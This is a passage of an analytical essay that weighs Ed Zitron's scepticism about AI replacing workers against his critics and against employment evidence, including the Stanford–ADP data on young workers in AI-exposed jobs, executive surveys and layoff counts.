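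A 27-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for 27 hours and produce something good. Zitron had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's claim that one of its models could write code for 30 hours straight, since nobody outside the company could inspect what it had produced. An employer would also need some way to spot the failures of a model that succeeds half the time, and much office work, unlike METR's tasks, has no answer that can be checked. Luu thinks that models have improved enormously, but has called METR's progress benchmark meaningless and prefers to judge models by using them. Luu described making a new regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, with a few minutes of human attention. By Luu's estimate, the same project would probably have cost more than a million dollars before LLMs.

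GitHub, Microsoft's software hosting service, did something similar on a larger scale in 2026. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. One engineer, with a team behind him, did most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, which is less than the median engineer's salary, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub has an interest in the story because it sells Copilot. Still, this was a large commercial product, which does not fit Zitron's claim in February that every impressive example of Claude Code's work was a toy app or a website much like ones in its training data.

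AI is unusually well suited to rewriting existing software, because the old program shows what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two. They have no such reference when deciding what to build in the first place.

Zitron responded to reports that Spotify's best engineers had stopped writing code by asking whether the company was releasing more software, or better software. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Testing, approval and a shortage of ideas worth building could all contribute to the gap.

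A 30% increase in releases per developer could still have a large effect on employment. If customers want no more software than before, a company can keep up with about 23% fewer developers (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77), but it needs all of them if demand also rises by 30%. The weak growth in downloads suggests that demand may not be rising that much, though a business may value new software that few people download.

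### The critics and what they criticised

Two long attacks on Zitron appeared in 2026: Piper's essay in April and Luu's review, which drew wide attention, later in the year. Both deal with company finances at least as much as with work, though people now cite them as proof that he is wrong about AI in general. In November, Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quoted Luu's review beside Nick Heer's complaint that Zitron's default position is that AI has little use.

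Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones. Luu said Zitron repeats himself so much that reading his work in order would have produced only a handful of distinct claims. Luu then read or skimmed the linked posts, dropped predictions that were untestable or bound to come true, and concluded that Zitron had been "wrong on roughly everything".

This is a reasonable method for a blog post, but it can't produce a reliable error rate. Nobody knows how ChatGPT picked the list, and one person did the scoring. Luu had a good reason to leave out near-certainties, since anyone can improve a record by predicting the obvious, but leaving them out lowers Zitron's score. The review was fair to Zitron in places. A Reddit user had counted OpenAI's failure to collapse within two years against him, and Luu pointed out that Zitron had predicted either a collapse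 or a lot more fundraising, and the fundraising happened. Luu also expected the review to contain errors, corrected one about which OpenAI model Zitron had meant, and disclosed a long-held view that people underestimate how far AI can displace workers.

The table sorts some of the disputed claims by how much they matter to the jobs forecast.

| Zitron's claim | Critic's answer | Bearing on jobs |
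|---|---|---|
| Generative AI was at or near its peak (mid-2024) | The Argument: progress was faster in 2024–2026 than in 2022–2024 | Direct, because his case needs the models to stall |
| Models had the "same efficacy" as a year earlier (January 2026) | Luu: obviously false at the time | Direct, for the same reason |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was absurd | Luu: Gemini reached 750 million | Slight, because a user is not a replaced worker |
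| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Luu: revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025 | None |
| OpenAI probably counts free use as revenue | The Argument: Zitron admits he has no proof | Only through the price of AI |

The critics are right about capability. Zitron repeatedly said that the models could not get much better, and he kept saying it after they did. Piper added that Zitron supports his view of AI coding with studies from 2024 and 2025 of much weaker models, and his use of the METR trial is a clear example of this. His record is a good reason to ignore his claims that progress is about to stop.

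But neither Piper nor Luu shows that AI is replacing workers at scale. Piper's evidence that AI is useful includes reproducing academic papers, putting coding projects online and finding a child's football club. Her most important claim for employment is that AI makes programmers more productive. The occupation has 1.9 million American workers, who earn about $250 billion a year in total, but Piper does not say whether to expect fewer programmers or more software as a result. Luu's regex engine example does not show that AI replaced workers either, because nobody would otherwise have paid anyone to do the project.

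Zitron's financial argument bears on employment because, if AI companies charge less than their product costs to run, a collapse of the kind he expects would make AI workers more expensive. He found users of OpenAI's Codex who had run up between $1,000 and $2,000 of use in a week on a $200-a-month subscription. The Argument compared them to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who lose the owner money without ruining the business. If OpenAI charged them in full, a year at that pace would cost between $52,000 and $104,000, or 40–80% of the median engineer's salary. The agent would then have to save a large part of an engineer's time to be worth buying. That is a much harder test than at $200 a month, but GitHub's rewrite would probably have passed it.

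Luu argued that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless and no lab ever improved on its current models, those models would still change a fair amount of work. Zitron could therefore be right about the bubble and still be wrong about jobs.

### Zitron's position since August

Zitron (2026) gave a fuller account of his view in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* on 25 August. He wrote that LLMs can do "more" than they used to and are useful for speeding up "small units of work" that a person can keep track of. He objects to handing over the whole job because the models cannot be relied on to do even familiar tasks correctly every time, and because an agent with access to a computer may delete files. This fits Luu's observation that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

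This is a considerable retreat from "basically the same", and it leaves him with a better argument. A model can improve a great deal and still make occasional mistakes that do more harm than its help is worth, so evidence of progress alone no longer refutes him. Refuting him would take evidence that companies hand over whole pieces of work and are satisfied with the results, or that checking the work now takes little effort. Luu's own experience falls somewhere in between. Luu had ChatGPT and Claude check the review for errors, a job at which they had been nearly useless a year earlier. Both found real mistakes, but ChatGPT also flagged jokes and statements that were generally true, and Luu had to separate these from the real mistakes.

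Zitron occasionally tests the tools, mostly on small jobs at home. One tool took half an hour to more or less fix a problem with his son's Minecraft add-on. Another installed a Minecraft mod, then broke several things when he asked it to make a game controller work with the menus. These are fair complaints about a consumer product but weak evidence about what a professional team can do with agents, tests and a $120,000 budget.

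Zitron wrote that the newsletter and podcast are now his business, with nearly 115,000 subscribers, and that he no longer really does his other job. Most of his newsletters that summer were about money, with titles such as *The AI Demand Bubble* and *The Subprime Data Center Crisis*. He still expects little from the models themselves. In August 2026, he told readers who ask him to imagine what AI could do in a year that he had tried and come up with "the same thing, I guess?"

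## What employment data have shown since 2025

Better AI models support the forecast of job losses only if they lead employers to need fewer people. Economists studying whole workforces have mostly found no sign of this so far. Those studying young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have found a growing employment gap, but they disagree about how much of it AI explains.

### Little change overall

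In an early study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours, although productivity rose, according to the summary in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). Their estimates for whole workplaces were also close to zero. But the study describes 2024, before coding agents could do much.

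The paper that summarises the Danish work reports a similar result for the United States. Earnings rose in the occupations more exposed to LLMs, and unemployment there hardly changed. Unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of how graduates are faring, though, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, which first-time job seekers don't have.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation, or the occupational mix. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should be shrinking relative to the rest. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers described the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch as broadly stable. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change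 had begun before AI was widely used. The lab's June 2026 update, quoted in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, still found "no connection" between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab saw a pattern much like the one during the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though somewhat sharper in the early months.

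The occupational mix can't show whether beginners or experienced workers hold the jobs. If a bank hires an experienced analyst instead of a graduate, the number of analysts stays the same. Even a steep fall among beginners barely changes the total. If people in their early twenties make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by a fifth, the occupation shrinks by 2%.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Some 69% of the firms used AI. Yet more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. People often quote the share as "over 80%", the figure in the February version of the paper, which Yotzov and colleagues revised in March. According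 to a breakdown that Charter reported from Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the survey, 5% of executives said AI had reduced headcount, mostly by less than 5%, and 4% said AI had increased it.

The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees who answered the same questions expected employment to rise by 0.5%. A 0.7% cut among the 163 million Americans at work in May 2025 would be about 1.1 million jobs, while the lower end of Amodei's unemployment range would require the loss of nearly 10 million. By summer 2026, executives in a larger survey of nearly 9,000 across seven countries predicted little net effect on jobs, although more than 40% of firms expected AI to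 raise or lower their own headcount.

The respondents are well informed about their own firms, but their answers can't cover firms that don't exist yet. They also know much more about the people they dismissed than about the people they would have hired without AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University had data better suited to detecting a drop in hiring. Their sample, drawn from the payroll company ADP's anonymous monthly records, covered between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how much an LLM could help with or take over each task, and tracked employment in each group by age.

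The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the group of jobs most exposed to AI had grown by about 4% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups by June 2026 and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

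The often-quoted 16% figure comes from an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reported it as a relative decline after adjusting for events at individual firms. It does not mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs, or even that their number fell by 16%. The table lists the figures in circulation, all of which measure change since late 2022.

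| Figure | Data up to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Decline relative to less exposed jobs, adjusted for firm-level shocks |
| 16% | September 2025 | The same |
| 15% | July 2025 | Shortfall against less exposed young workers, with no adjustment |
| 19% | June 2026 | The same |
| 11% | June 2026 | Actual fall in young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups |

The adjustment works by comparing jobs within the same firm. For each age group, the economists fitted a model of roughly this form:

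log (expected employment) = firm-and-month effect + firm-and-exposure effect + exposure-and-month effect

The firm-and-month effect absorbs anything that hits the whole firm at once, such as a lost contract. The firm-and-exposure effect absorbs lasting differences, such as a bank employing more analysts than cleaners. The exposure-and-month effect shows how exposed jobs fared against other jobs in the same firm. The comparison leaves out the cut if a bank halves all its hiring of young people, but includes it if the bank stops hiring young analysts and keeps hiring young cleaners.

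Comparing workers within the same firm is a sensible way to remove the troubles of particular firms, but the resulting estimates have proved fragile. They changed more than the simple estimates when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes. They still point to a decline for young workers, though their precision varies between samples. The economists now lead with the unadjusted figure of 19%. The 16% figure comes from an older, less reliable calculation.

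Stanford and ADP also publish regular updates on a public dashboard. In July 2026 Platformer reported that the most exposed jobs on the dashboard had shrunk by 0.5%, while the least exposed had grown by 0.2%. It also reported that early-career jobs had shrunk by 2.7% that year, while jobs for people aged 35 to 40 had grown by 1.6%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 19% figure, because the exposure figures combine workers of all ages and the age figures combine jobs at all levels of exposure.

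The best evidence linking AI to the gap comes from Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to automate tasks or to help with them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, and the association weakened steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it for help. The fall was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, although occupations that are easier to automate may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

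### Hiring that never happened

In the ADP data, the number of young workers in exposed jobs shrank because fewer people joined. Young workers left their employers less often after 2022 in both exposed and other jobs, but the gap in hiring between the two groups widened.

Zitron's test looks for dismissals, so it can't detect jobs lost through reduced hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and each year a fifth of them leave and it hires 20 more. If AI lets it hire only 10 a year, it has 90 juniors after one year and 82 after two. It has lost nearly a fifth of its junior jobs without dismissing anyone. Reporters can't interview the people it would otherwise have hired, because those people don't know they would have got the job.

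A firm that passed his test would show what the AI was doing, whereas payroll data can show only that fewer people were hired. A fairer test would ask for a firm that cut junior hiring and can show that AI now does the work. Firms may also have dismissed some workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others on California unemployment claims, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

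In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to automation, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its path from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". They thought AI might be a cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. RAISE US has an interest in the subject because it exists to fund training and new careers. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

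The shortfall of 1.5 million is measured against a projected trend, so its size depends on where the trend line starts and how steeply it rises. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected total and built up over about seven years. If the trend's annual growth rate were two-thirds of a percentage point lower, the gap would vanish. Retirement is one reason to expect slower growth than before the pandemic. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* notes that the number of retired Americans is growing faster than at any time in recent history, which leaves fewer people to fill jobs of any kind. But a trend that started at the bottom of the 2008–09 recession would probably rise more steeply and make the gap larger.

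The report's other main figure, which doesn't rely on a trend, is that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. An ageing population alone can't explain this difference, but the starting month affects the comparison because employers had hired heavily just before it.

Job postings offer some support for the idea that the harm is falling on beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it barely moved. According to figures in Platformer, US postings for software work had risen by 15% since February 2025, with senior roles making up 71% of the increase. This doesn't show that postings for juniors fell, since other roles made up the remaining 29%.

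### Other explanations for the gap

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed before adjusting for interest rates, and by 17.8 points after. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall.

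This reply is weaker for office jobs than it appears from the numbers. The economists' measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss what happened to technology companies that depend on investors' money. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards raised this possibility in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. Her interviewer had cited government figures in which employment fell by 0.2% in 18 exposed occupations and rose by 0.8% elsewhere. She called them "illustrative, but not definitive", because companies that depend on investment may hold back on hiring if they expect rates to rise.

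The Stanford economists tested the usual explanation for job losses in technology, which is overhiring during the pandemic. The gap they had found hardly changed when they excluded computer occupations, and shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms. They also tested the more general claim that exposed occupations were already declining before ChatGPT, as Frank and others had documented. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall brought the two groups back to their 2018–19 positions by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. A correction for overhiring should have ended at the earlier level, so the further fall is good evidence against the overhiring argument, though it doesn't identify what caused that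 fall.

The Stanford economists have more trouble ruling out education as an explanation. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists argue that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, since LLMs are best at the written knowledge that universities teach. That is plausible, but if young graduates are struggling for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate would be closer to the truth. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which supports the economists' case.

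The ADP figures may not hold for the whole country, because they overrepresent large firms and young people may have found work at firms outside the sample. In the American Community Survey, a government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 21 points in the government survey and 23 in the ADP data. The Stanford result is therefore better supported for the office jobs that Amodei and Zitron are arguing about than the national comparison suggests.

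### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first three months of 2026 and cited AI for nearly half of them, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Such counts are popular because they seem to require no statistical inference, since the employer knows why it cut the jobs and has said so.

Edwards doubts that the employer knows why it cut jobs. A company may have hired too many people in the pandemic, be nervous about the economy and hope that AI will let it manage with fewer staff, all at once. She argued that it then mentions AI in the press release because shareholders reward that explanation most. Executives answering a central bank's survey get no such reward, which may be why so few reported AI cutting jobs.

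But AI washing doesn't show that the true number of jobs lost to AI is small, because layoff counts also miss some of those jobs. A company that fears bad publicity can leave AI out of its announcement, and one that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Nobody knows whether the missed jobs outnumber the job cuts wrongly blamed on AI, so the uncertainty favors neither Zitron's case nor Amodei's.

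### Three economists

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in their paper that the payroll data do not establish cause and that they are making no predictions. Brynjolfsson expressed more alarm in July 2026, when he helped to organise *We Must Act Now*, a statement by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives, and said he worried about being unready for "the tsunami that's coming". The statement warned that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could displace workers on a large scale, but it did not estimate how many jobs would be affected.

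Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, also signed the statement, which drew attention because he had been a prominent sceptic. As Yotzov and colleagues note, he had estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Signing a statement about what AI "may" do does not withdraw that estimate, but it suggests that he takes the possibility of much stronger AI more seriously than the estimate implies. Economists were far from agreed. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists the month before, which Platformer cited, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

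Edwards accepts more of the case for job losses than her reputation as an optimist suggests. She told Platformer that she believes AI is already both destroying and creating jobs, and that firms will "absolutely" manage with fewer people. She also found it intuitive that the effect would show up in hiring. But she rejects the conclusion that this will lead to a permanently unemployed class, because people who lose one job usually find another.

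She thinks a weak labour market explains almost all of young workers' difficulties. When many people apply for each job, employers can ask for more experience, which beginners lack. This explains why young workers do badly, but it less easily explains why those in exposed jobs do worse than the rest. A hiring slowdown could hit exposed jobs harder because they more often require degrees, so more of their workers are looking for a first job at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this and found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, though the 18-to-21 group is small and its figures fluctuate.

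Edwards is confident about the longer run because of how the labour market recovered from the pandemic. Half of leisure and hospitality workers lost their jobs within three weeks in 2020, and the labour market recovered in about three years, with a lot of government help, once people started spending again. Those workers' employers needed them back when the restaurants reopened. But if software can do a bank analyst's work, a recovery in spending may bring the bank more business without leading it to rehire the analyst, who would need a different kind of job.
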